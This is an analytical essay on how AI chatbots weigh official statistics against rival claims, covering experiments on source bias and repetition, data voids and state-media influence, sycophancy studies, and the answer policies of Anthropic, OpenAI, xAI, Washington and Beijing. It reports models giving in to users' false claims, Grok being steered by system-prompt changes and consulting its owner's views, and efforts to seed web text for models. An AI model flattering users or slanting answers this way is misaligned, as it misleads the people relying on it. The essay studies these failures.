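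The preference for government sources can be slight. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, was affected much more by whether a claim had a source than by what the source was. Naming a government as the source raised the model's preference for a claim by 29.6 points over a claim with no source, but by only 3.4 points over a claim from a social media user.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models favoured the same source in their answers as in their behaviour, but the stated preference was significantly stronger. In 38, they said they preferred one source but behaved as if they preferred the other. A chatbot's claim to trust independent agencies more than captured ones is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat their figures.

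The experiment cannot show whether models can tell an independent agency from a politically controlled one, because the agencies were invented and had no track record. Argentina's INDEC under Moreno and Greece's ELSTAT under Georgiou would both have counted as "government". Both values were equally plausible and neither was the right answer, so the results measure which sources the models preferred, not how accurate they were. The models gave one-letter answers about tidy English tables, without reasoning step by step. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than today's leading models, which may behave differently.

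### Repeating a claim reversed the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether a social media claim could beat a government one if it appeared more often. They did this in three ways:

| What the model read alongside one government table | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|
| The rival claim in two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The rival claim in one table, naming both users | 6.2 points |
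| The rival claim in two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

Whenever the rival claim appeared in two tables, every model favoured it over the government's, even if the same user had posted both. The models reacted strongly to this repetition and only a little to a second independent source, although only the independent source adds evidence.

This could bias answers toward or against official statistics. A search about China's growth could return the official rate several times, from international bodies that all rely on it, and Rhodium's lower estimate only once. In August 2025, a search for the American jobs figures would have returned many articles repeating the president's charge that the figures were rigged.

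The researchers tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = 0.2 × D(without repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition)

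D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those the original model gave without repetition. The first term preserves the copy's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises it when repeating a table changes its answer. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training greatly reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government one:

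(45.9 − 9.55) ÷ 45.9 = 79.2%

The copy kept 72.5% of the original model's preference for government over unsourced claims. This result comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle, and nobody knows whether the method would work on messy web search results. The training also teaches a model to keep its original ranking of sources whether or not that ranking is right. If a model had favored INDEC's figures in 2010, this training would have made it favor them more consistently.

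### Source preferences with real names

When sources are real, a model may also draw on what it has learned about their reputations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose one of three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The experiment covered 3,855 events and sometimes hid or swapped the outlets' names.

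Swapping the outlet names on articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and a right-leaning article was chosen more often when it carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

Models give the same source different weight on different topics. In another experiment, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. This is encouraging, because an AI needs to treat the CDC's death counts differently from its page on vaccines and autism. But both are about health and come from the same agency, so matching a source to its subject isn't enough to tell them apart.

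Models can also fail to recognise a source. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown its name, but only 53% of the time when shown its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit the way models respond to names. A model might trust a false unemployment rate more if it appeared on a site with a name like a statistical agency's.

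These were mostly small, older models. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, included newer ones, such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, among 12 that they tested as agents. The agents searched the web for products, hotels and research papers that met a user's requirements. The researchers then looked at pairs of results in which one item met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted how often the agent chose only the worse item:

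| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Disfavoured | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavoured | Favoured | 2% |

The percentages cover only cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. A preferred name often outweighed a real difference in quality. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger source preferences than older ones, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

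Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained a model to choose the better of two items, and when the better item usually came from one source, the model learned to favour that source. Models may learn to favour statistical agencies in the same way, since decades of text connect the agencies' names with accurate figures. If so, a model could keep favouring figures that carry an agency's name for some time after a government has taken control of the agency. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not involve statistics.

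The agents relied less on the source when the researchers supplied information missing from the search results, and also when a prompt countered their preconceptions about the source. For an official statistic, the missing information might be the method, the publication date and the record of past revisions.

### When credible sources have published nothing

A model with web search can choose only among the sources it finds. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was publishing large amounts of text online for AI systems to absorb.

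*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, tested this against a simpler explanation. A data void is a topic on which credible sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. The researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. They asked from two countries, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each:

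13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 countries × 4 instances = 416 answers

The chatbots supported the false claim in only 21 answers (5%) and cited Pravda sites in 34 (8%). Almost all of those citations were in answers to very specific questions that mainstream news had not covered. If Russia had successfully planted its claims in the models, the claims should also have appeared in answers on widely covered topics. The sample is small and the questions were in English only, but the pattern fits data voids better than successful planting.

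Governments create data voids when they withhold statistics, as China did with youth unemployment in 2023 and India did with its 2021 death registrations. In both cases an AI could easily have given the most prominent remaining number without detecting that the official one was missing.

In the same audit, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim. About a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", so a reader would not learn that it was a known source of disinformation. An AI makes the same mistake if it describes the CDC's page and the vaccine studies as two views in an open debate.

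### Home countries, languages and state media

A model might also favour the government of the country where its developer is based. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek to rate world leaders and countries from 1 to 5. They collected 1,200 to 10,000 responses per model in March 2025.

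The results were mixed. DeepSeek's model rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of any place on the list. The model from Mistral, a French company, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and of China were higher when the questions were in Chinese.

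In a second experiment, the researchers told models from OpenAI and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, then asked whether they agreed with false statements about that leader. The more favourable the assigned view, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as a claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The models were partly playing a role, so this is weak evidence about how they normally behave, but it is still a reason to check flattering official figures, such as a high growth rate, as carefully as alarming ones.

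The language of the question may matter more than the developer's nationality. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty between Chinese and English. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) studied models choosing between conflicting texts in different languages and found some evidence that they favour the main language of the place they come from. But models from both East and West also tended to favour Chinese text and disfavour Russian.

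*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these differences. The researchers compared an open collection of web text, of the kind developers use for training, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

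Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, often without any sign of their original source. A model can't discount these unattributed copies for coming from a government.

The team then trained an older open-weight model, Llama 2, on state-scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of the time the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than those of the original model. In a blind test of commercial models, Waight and colleagues found that human raters judged the answer in Chinese more favourable than the one in English in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models described its government in its own language compared with English. This result is only a correlation, but it held when the team repeated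 the test on newer models.

These studies measured the tone of the models' answers, not the figures in them. A model could give the same growth rate in both languages and still leave Rhodium's objections out of its Chinese answer. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes a roughly similar case, in which DeepSeek's model was asked about the Chinese government's past failings in public health and replied that "it is important to focus on the positive achievements".

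State media can also affect a model through search. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave four models articles to read, then asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Wikipedia articles made the models' answers agree more with Wikipedia in seven of eight settings, as expected. State media articles reduced that agreement in eight of 16 settings and increased it in two. The models were old, and Wikipedia is not the final authority on disputed territories such as Crimea, but the experiment shows that a model's answers can change with the articles a search returns.

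In 2025, state media still made up only 0.2% of pages in the English web text that Li and colleagues examined. But the share of state media pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. When independent public broadcasters block crawlers to protect their work from AI companies, they also make models more likely to learn about a government from the outlets it controls.

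### Getting the official number right

An AI that has chosen the right source can still give the wrong number. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) report in *StatGPT*, an IMF paper, that chatbots frequently give official figures that look reasonable but are wrong. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) describes one of their tests. They asked for the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, according to the latest issue of the IMF's own *World Economic Outlook*, and repeated the request ten times in one conversation. Errors in such a table are hard to spot, because a growth rate of 1.9% in place of 2.3% would look normal.

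The geodemographics group of Britain's Market Research Society had a similar experience when it asked several chatbots and AI search tools for the United Kingdom's GDP in 1973. The group chose a year from before the internet so that only a few specialist sites would have the answer, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. The group's report, *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), found that every answer was within a plausible range and sounded authoritative, but few were right and no tool was right repeatedly.

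Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, an American think tank, tested chatbots on public data about education and work. The chatbots were often accurate when they defined a term or described where to find data, but they did much worse when asked for a specific number, such as the enrolment at one school.

As a remedy, Tebrake and colleagues propose to stop models from producing the numbers themselves. In their system, a language model turns the user's question into a database query, and the agency's database returns the published figure. Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, similarly found that models analyzed data much more accurately when they ran code than when they only reasoned about the data.

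A database query prevents the AI from misquoting an official figure, but it can't show whether the figure is true. In 2011 a query would have returned Argentina's false inflation rate exactly as published. The IMF paper also calls for better metadata, the notes that accompany a series, which would help here if they included INDEC's own warning about its figures for 2007 to 2015.

Some newer agents can find current figures quickly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, asked four agents with web search to estimate 16 American indicators, including jobs and inflation, every hour until the government published each one. Over six months, the best agent, GPT-5, tied with a survey of professional economists. The researchers scored both by how well their estimates explained the stock market's reaction to each release:

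score = (consensus error − agent error) ÷ (consensus error + agent error)

Each error is a sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual market moves. An agent as good as the economists scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

As a check, the researchers let the agents continue for five days after publication. The agents' estimates moved to the official value, so they were able to find it and did use it. For American data in 2026, that is the right behaviour. But agents that copied every official number would also have passed, so the check could not show whether these agents had any reason to trust the figure.

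Such agents are unreliable for detecting tampering with official figures because they are designed to predict what the government will publish. If an agent had been accurate for years and then began to miss in the same direction every month, somebody might be tampering with the figure. But in Argentina, a good agent would soon have learned to forecast INDEC's false inflation rate instead of the real one. To detect the falsification, it would have had to estimate inflation from shop prices, as Cavallo did, and ignore INDEC's earlier figures.

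### Confidence and pressure from users

An AI should also express the right amount of confidence in a figure. Schuster and colleagues provide some evidence on whether models do this. They repeated their experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered". When neither table had a source, the two values were equally plausible, so the third option was clearly the best. In that case, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. The highest probability was 59.4%, from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

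A model that splits its probability evenly between A and B is not overconfident internally. But a user sees only the answer it picks, which doesn't show how close the choice was. The confident wrong answers about British GDP have the same defect. Neither experiment fully tests calibration.

Users can also talk a model out of a correct answer, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured it for medical facts in 1.2 million trials. They took 500 questions with verified answers and wrote a plausible false claim about each. In some trials the user included the false claim in the first message. In others the user contradicted the model after it had answered correctly.

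The five open-weight models accepted the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came in the first message and in 6.99% when the user pushed back. Under pushback, the rate ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a model from DeepSeek. (GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the answers, including its own, but its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters.) The models gave in 9.01% of the time when the users pushing back said they were doctors, compared with 5.05% for laypeople.

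When the researchers put the verified answer in the model's instructions, the rate under pushback fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%. So an AI that looks up the correct unemployment rate may still abandon it if the user keeps insisting that the figure is fake.

Citing several fake sources in the first message raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%, but citing them after the model had answered lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. The models' written reasoning shows that they examined the fake evidence more closely when it came after their answer.

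In this experiment the user was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Never changing an answer would be a bad rule for official statistics. In 2010, a user who insisted that Argentina's official inflation rate was false would have been right, and could have cited provincial price indexes to prove it. The study can't show whether the models would have accepted good evidence, because none of the users had any.

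### A test with disputed figures

None of these experiments tested whether a model trusts an agency less after a government has taken it over. Nor did any of them test how models handle the CDC's changed page. The method of Schuster and colleagues would need only a small extension to do the first. Researchers could keep the invented agencies and give each one a short history. In one version the agency is independent, in another the government has just replaced its statisticians and stopped publishing its methods, and in a third a politician has accused it of fraud without evidence. Two differences would then matter:

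effect of a takeover = P(official figure, independent agency) − P(official figure, captured agency)

effect of an accusation = P(official figure, no accusation) − P(official figure, baseless accusation)

The first difference should be clearly above zero and the second close to zero. If both were large, the model would be reacting to any controversy. If both were near zero, it would be deferring to the word "government" regardless of the agency's history. A further version of the experiment could repeat the accusation in ten articles to see whether the second difference grows.

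To make the test more realistic, researchers could use real disputes and ask leading models for Argentina's inflation in 2005, 2010 and 2017, Greece's deficit for 2009, American job growth in July 2025 and India's Covid deaths. They should ask in several languages, with and without web search, and repeat each question, because one right answer may be luck. The models' training data probably covers these scandals, so good results could reflect memory more than judgment. New disputes, such as the one over Argentina's postponed price index, would test judgment better.

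To test models on the CDC's page, the researchers could ask whether vaccines cause autism, then paste in the agency's new wording, then have a user who claims to be a doctor insist that the wording is correct. A good answer would be a direct "no" at each step, with an accurate description of the page.

Researchers could use the payroll figures to test a model's calibration. On the day of each jobs report, they could ask the model for a range that has a 90% chance of containing BLS's third estimate. If the model is well calibrated, about 22 of the third estimates should fall inside its ranges over 24 months. If only 12 did, the model would be far too confident in the first estimates. If all 24 did and the ranges were several hundred thousand jobs wide, the model would be expressing more doubt than BLS's record of revisions justifies.

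## Rules that companies and governments have written for AI answers

Nobody has yet run those tests, but AI companies have written down how they want their models to answer. The United States has also written rules for the AI its government buys, and China regulates what chatbots may tell the public.

### Anthropic: official status does not settle a question

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have and which it also uses to train them. The constitution says Claude's confidence should match the evidence even when this puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies".

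A model can follow this rule and still rely on government statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' record is itself evidence, so the model should have accepted the bureau's figure of 73,000 jobs added in July 2025. But it should not have accepted Argentina's official inflation rate for 2010 merely because the government had published it.

Other passages could make Claude more reluctant to contradict an agency. Anthropic wants it to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them could have an outsized effect on society. But Askell and colleagues also say that Claude may call things false and should disagree with experts when it has good reason. They class deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

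They also count technically true statements as deception if Claude uses them to create a false impression. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, answering "According to the CDC, studies have not ruled out a link" would be deceptive in this way. But Claude may answer within a framework that is clear from context. Their example is explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. By the same reasoning, Claude can use the official growth rate to say whether China is on course for its growth target.

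### OpenAI: reliable sources and proportionate attention

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains many sample answers, marked as good or bad. The passages quoted here come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI has revised it since, and the company's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That would cover a question such as "Why did the BLS rig the jobs figures?"

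OpenAI wants its model to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can differ, and OpenAI does not say which should take priority when they do. The official figure for China's growth, for example, is very widely accepted, since the big international bodies all use it, but the evidence for it is much weaker than that acceptance suggests.

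One of the sample answers happens to involve an official statistic. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI marks 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as a bad answer because it is probably out of date. It approves "approximately 6,972,807" as of January 2025, from Worldometer, a website that reworks United Nations data. But the second number is 14% higher, and the population would have had to grow by at least 4.5% a year to get there, several times the world average. Most of the gap must come from a disagreement between the census and the UN data, and the example treats it as a matter of dates. A better answer would be that the census counted 6.1 million people in 2022, that UN-based estimates are nearer 7 million, and that growth alone can't explain the difference. (The approved answer also ignores OpenAI's own advice to round uncertain numbers.)

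OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Hedging by reflex therefore makes an answer worse when the official figure is sound. Giving no answer also ranks above giving a hedged wrong one, so a model asked how many of Gaza's dead were fighters does better to say that no reliable figure exists than to give one side's number with a caveat.

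The model should normally express doubt in ordinary words rather than percentages or confidence intervals, though it may give a range for a number it is unsure of. It has no reason to leave out the published margin of error on the monthly payroll change, because that figure describes the survey and not the model's confidence in its own answer.

The two companies differ most over instructions from the businesses and agencies that build products on their models. Suppose Argentina's government had run a public information chatbot in 2011 and told it to state INDEC's inflation rate as fact. OpenAI wants its models to follow such developers "without trying to police the truth", and relies on its usage policies to deal with developers who deceive people. Anthropic lets its customers stop Claude from discussing a subject, but not make it give false information that could deceive users. Claude could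 have declined to discuss inflation, but should not have presented INDEC's rate as true.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI repeats a stronger commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages. A system message, or system prompt, contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

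### xAI: new instructions every few weeks

A company can change a chatbot's system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly changed Grok's system prompt in 2025.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or President Trump spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who had acted without approval, according to Fortune (2025). If the instruction had still been in place in August, it could have led Grok to ignore most articles explaining why Trump's charge against BLS was baseless.

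In May another unapproved change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts, as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports. In that month's prompt, xAI warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to a July article in Fortune (2025). On its own, that instruction is close to Anthropic's guidance on official bodies, but Anthropic adds that evidence and sound reasoning should replace deference.

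Under xAI's instructions of 6 July, when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok had to find "diverse sources representing all parties" and assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. Grok was also told not to avoid making politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

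Seeking the views of all parties makes sense for a lawsuit but much less for a statistic. Four weeks later, a model following the instruction on the jobs report would have had to present an unsupported accusation alongside a survey of more than 600,000 workplaces. The Grok 4 prompt that programmer and blogger Simon Willison saved on 11 July (simonw, 2025) drops the word "statistics" and applies the rule to "controversial" queries. The change hardly helps, because a politician can make any figure controversial by attacking it.

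xAI told Grok that it could make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but the instruction evidently did not work as intended. Within days of the change, Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI temporarily withdrew the instruction. The wording itself looks harmless. It would cover, for example, the claim that the official inflation rate was false, which was politically incorrect in Buenos Aires in 2011 but well substantiated.

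The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the New York Times measured the effect of the changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under its successive prompts. By 11 July, its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. A version sold to businesses without the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift.

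Grok's answers about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 changed between May and July. In May it declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June it told a user that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, which several studies support, and Musk, the company's owner, accused it of "parroting legacy media". In July it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The last two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because incidents and deaths are different measures. But the change followed Musk's complaint, and The Decoder mentions no new data behind it.

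xAI reinstated the permission to be politically incorrect on 15 July. It also added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, as Willison (2025) noted. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. No line in its prompt told it to do that, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views*, so someone reading the published instructions could not have predicted it.

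### What Washington requires of the AI it buys

President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025, nine days before he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, though a company may prefer to train one model for both the government and the public.

The order requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that it does not slant its answers to favour dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user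 asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay for the system's removal.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance relies mainly on paperwork, requiring agencies to obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, model documentation and user materials. Agencies must also obtain a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

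Neither the order nor the guidance covers what a vendor's model should do when an agency's own figure or statement is in dispute. Suppose the health department buys a chatbot and an employee asks it whether vaccines cause autism. A straightforward reading of "truth-seeking" favours the answer "no", because the order puts scientific inquiry first and does not make an agency's statements the measure of truth. But if the CDC's page counts as reliable information, then reliable information is "contradictory", and the model has to acknowledge an uncertainty that the research does not support.

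The department that rewrote the page would also be the customer judging whether the chatbot was truthful, so a vendor could give vague answers to protect its contract. This concern is based on the vendor's incentives, not on a documented case.

The order's neutrality requirement has a similar gap, because it offers no test for telling a factual finding from a partisan judgment. An AI that says there is no evidence of rigging at BLS contradicts the president who signed the order. That statement is still a factual finding, and one party's dislike of it does not make it partisan.

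### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, regulate the answers that AI services give to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". They may not generate false and harmful information, or content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

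A technical document from February 2024 describes how providers are to test a model. They write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. They write another 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and check that it refuses no more than 5%. The second test prevents a provider from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether.

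The measures do not specifically forbid chatbots from questioning the growth rate, and they require providers to make their output more accurate. In principle, that could justify mentioning Rhodium's much lower estimate. But the government that publishes the growth rate also decides what counts as false information, and it has already censored economists' doubts about the figure. A cautious provider would have its model give only the official rate.

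An American vendor that displeases an agency risks losing a contract, while a Chinese provider risks losing its permission to operate. The Chinese rules differ even more from those of OpenAI, which regards refusing to discuss a sensitive topic as an agenda in itself because the refusal implicitly endorses the existing narrative. OpenAI's example of a bad answer evades a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

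### Four policies and the answers they give

A company writing a rule for disputed official figures has roughly four policies to choose from. Its model could repeat the official figure by default, follow the consensus of experts, judge the evidence directly, or report the dispute without judging it. The texts above mix these policies. Applied without exceptions, they would produce the following answers:

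| Question | Repeat the official figure | Follow expert consensus | Judge the evidence | Report the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US jobs added, July 2025 (asked that August) | 73,000 | 73,000 | About 73,000, with a wide margin | BLS says 73,000; the president says the figure is rigged |
| Argentina's average yearly inflation, late 2007 to early 2011 | About 8% | About 20% | About 20% | The government says 8%; private estimators say 20% |
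| Do vaccines cause autism? | Studies have not ruled it out | No | No large study has found a link | The CDC and most researchers disagree |
| China's growth, 2025 | 5.0% | No consensus | Probably below 5.0% | Official 5.0%; Rhodium 2.5% to 3.0% |

**Repeating the official figure** has arithmetic on its side. Suppose a model handles 1,000 official figures and that 10 of them are false. If it repeats them all, it makes 10 errors. Now let it judge for itself, and suppose that it catches nine of the ten false figures but also wrongly rejects 5% of the 990 sound ones:

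errors = 1 + (0.05 × 990) ≈ 51

These numbers are only illustrative, but when falsification is rare, a model's judgment has to be very accurate to beat simple deference. In this example, the model would have to reject fewer than 1% of the sound figures. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, but they accept that firm rules are better where individual judgment may not be robust enough or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Both conditions seem to apply to a chatbot arguing with a user who insists that the unemployment rate is fake.

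However, the 10 errors occur where a government has captured its statistical agency, and those are the cases in which people most need another source. A model with this policy would have repeated Argentina's false inflation rate for nearly nine years. Worse, the policy gives a government another reason to take over its statistical agency if it knows chatbots will repeat whatever the agency publishes.

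Defenders of the default can add exceptions that require more than an accusation, such as the removal of the responsible statisticians, secret changes of method, or a lasting gap between the official figure and independent data. Argentina met all of these conditions by 2008, and BLS met none when it published its July 2025 report. I think this answers most of the objection, but somebody still has to decide whether an exception applies. The default also has to be limited to figures that an agency produces under a published method, or it would cover the CDC's vaccine page.

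Following expert consensus protects better against political capture, because a government that controls one agency does not control researchers in other countries. Kennedy could change the CDC's page, but he could not change the Danish studies. Experts can also examine a survey's design or a study's confounders more reliably than a chatbot answering in a few seconds.

Often, though, there is no consensus, or it comes late or is less independent than it looks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) took four and a half years to find Argentina in breach of its obligations, and its figures for China come from China itself. One complaint about OpenAI's first Model Spec, posted with *On OpenAI's Model Spec* on the forum LessWrong, was that popular opinion seemed to determine both what gets attention and what counts as true. The remedy is to count separate bodies of evidence rather than the institutions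 that endorse a figure. The estimates of India's Covid toll, for example, drew on overlapping death registrations, so they should not count as fully separate. This goes beyond following a consensus, because the model has to work out why the experts agree.

**Judging the evidence directly** is the only one of these policies that could have produced the right inflation rate for Argentina before any international body had ruled on it. It also keeps working if the institutions that a model would otherwise rely on lose their independence. Anthropic's line about official bodies and xAI's line about independent analysis both suggest this approach.

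AI models are unreliable judges of contested statistics. The experiments on conflicting sources found that models misquote published figures, give weight to claims because they are repeated, and sometimes defer to users who are wrong. Models may also reflect their makers' biases. Grok's "independent analysis" comes from a model whose owner had its instructions rewritten over a weekend. An agency with career staff and a published method has a better claim to independence.

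Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a sounder reply is that users can check the evidence themselves. An AI that rejects Argentina's official inflation rate can point to the provincial price indexes and online prices. If its only reason is a general sense that the government is untrustworthy, it should not overrule the agency. With such evidence, it should calculate how far to move from the official figure based on how accurate each source has been.

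**Reporting the dispute without judging** appeals to companies because it offends fewer people. It is also defensible, because a single system that tells millions of people what to conclude has a kind of influence that no newspaper has had, and an accurate account of who claims what leaves the conclusion to the reader. This policy is close to the best answer available for China's growth, where experts disagree even about whether the official figures are too high or too low.

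Elsewhere it produces false balance. Any politician could get a caveat attached to an official number by posting on social media, and the caveat would look the same whether the accuser had price data or no evidence. The experiment on the CDC's new wording suggests that such a caveat can do harm. OpenAI forbids "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists. Its rule of giving attention in proportion to the evidence is the natural fix, but following it requires judging the evidence.

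The LessWrong critique recommends a better use of neutrality, in which a model separates empirical claims from value judgments and labels each. Answers about the disputed childhood vaccine schedule need that separation.

### One model answering millions of people

Suppose 1,000 newsrooms each have a 5% chance of misjudging an official figure. If they work independently, about 50 get it wrong, and the other 950 can correct them. If they all rely on the same AI, and it has the same 5% chance of error, the expected number of mistakes is still 50, but there is now a 5% chance that all 1,000 newsrooms are wrong and none is left to notice.

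This argument supports caution about overruling an agency, but it also supports caution about deferring to one. If every chatbot repeated a falsified number, rival estimates like those that exposed Argentina's false figures would reach fewer people. Under either policy, a chatbot can reduce the danger by giving its source and date and explaining any departure from the official figure, so that users can find the mistake themselves.

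Users also need a way to find out what a company has told its model. The February change to Grok is encouraging because users could read the prompt, spotted the line and got it removed. But few companies allow this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as publishing their system prompts in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as publishing none for their leading systems. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, so either xAI had stopped or Willison was not counting it. Even Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

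Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's promise that no system message compromises ChatGPT's objectivity if they can't read those messages. The company rightly argues that public rules help people tell a bug from an intended behaviour, and it has released tests of how well its models follow the rules. The weakness of Anthropic's constitution is its accessibility. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if the company thinks the document is inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that people can use.

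The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a public record of its revisions. An AI company that lets its model overrule such an agency could reasonably keep a similar record, listing each official series that the model does not adopt, since when, and on what evidence. Governments would press the company to remove entries, but the public could see that an entry had been deleted, whereas it usually cannot see a change to a system prompt.

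## How to weigh an official figure against rival estimates

An AI company that kept a public record of the official figures its model rejects would need a method for deciding which to list. Statisticians worked out most of the arithmetic long ago. Deciding whom to believe about something you can't check yourself is harder, and philosophers have discussed it since Plato.

### How a novice can choose between experts

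In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use without becoming an expert: the arguments each side makes, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records.

He thinks track records may be the best of these. A novice can sometimes check an expert's answers because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anybody there will be able to look up and see. Economic statistics are often like this. Outsiders can't verify the first estimate of American payrolls on the morning it comes out, but a year or so later they can compare it with tax records.

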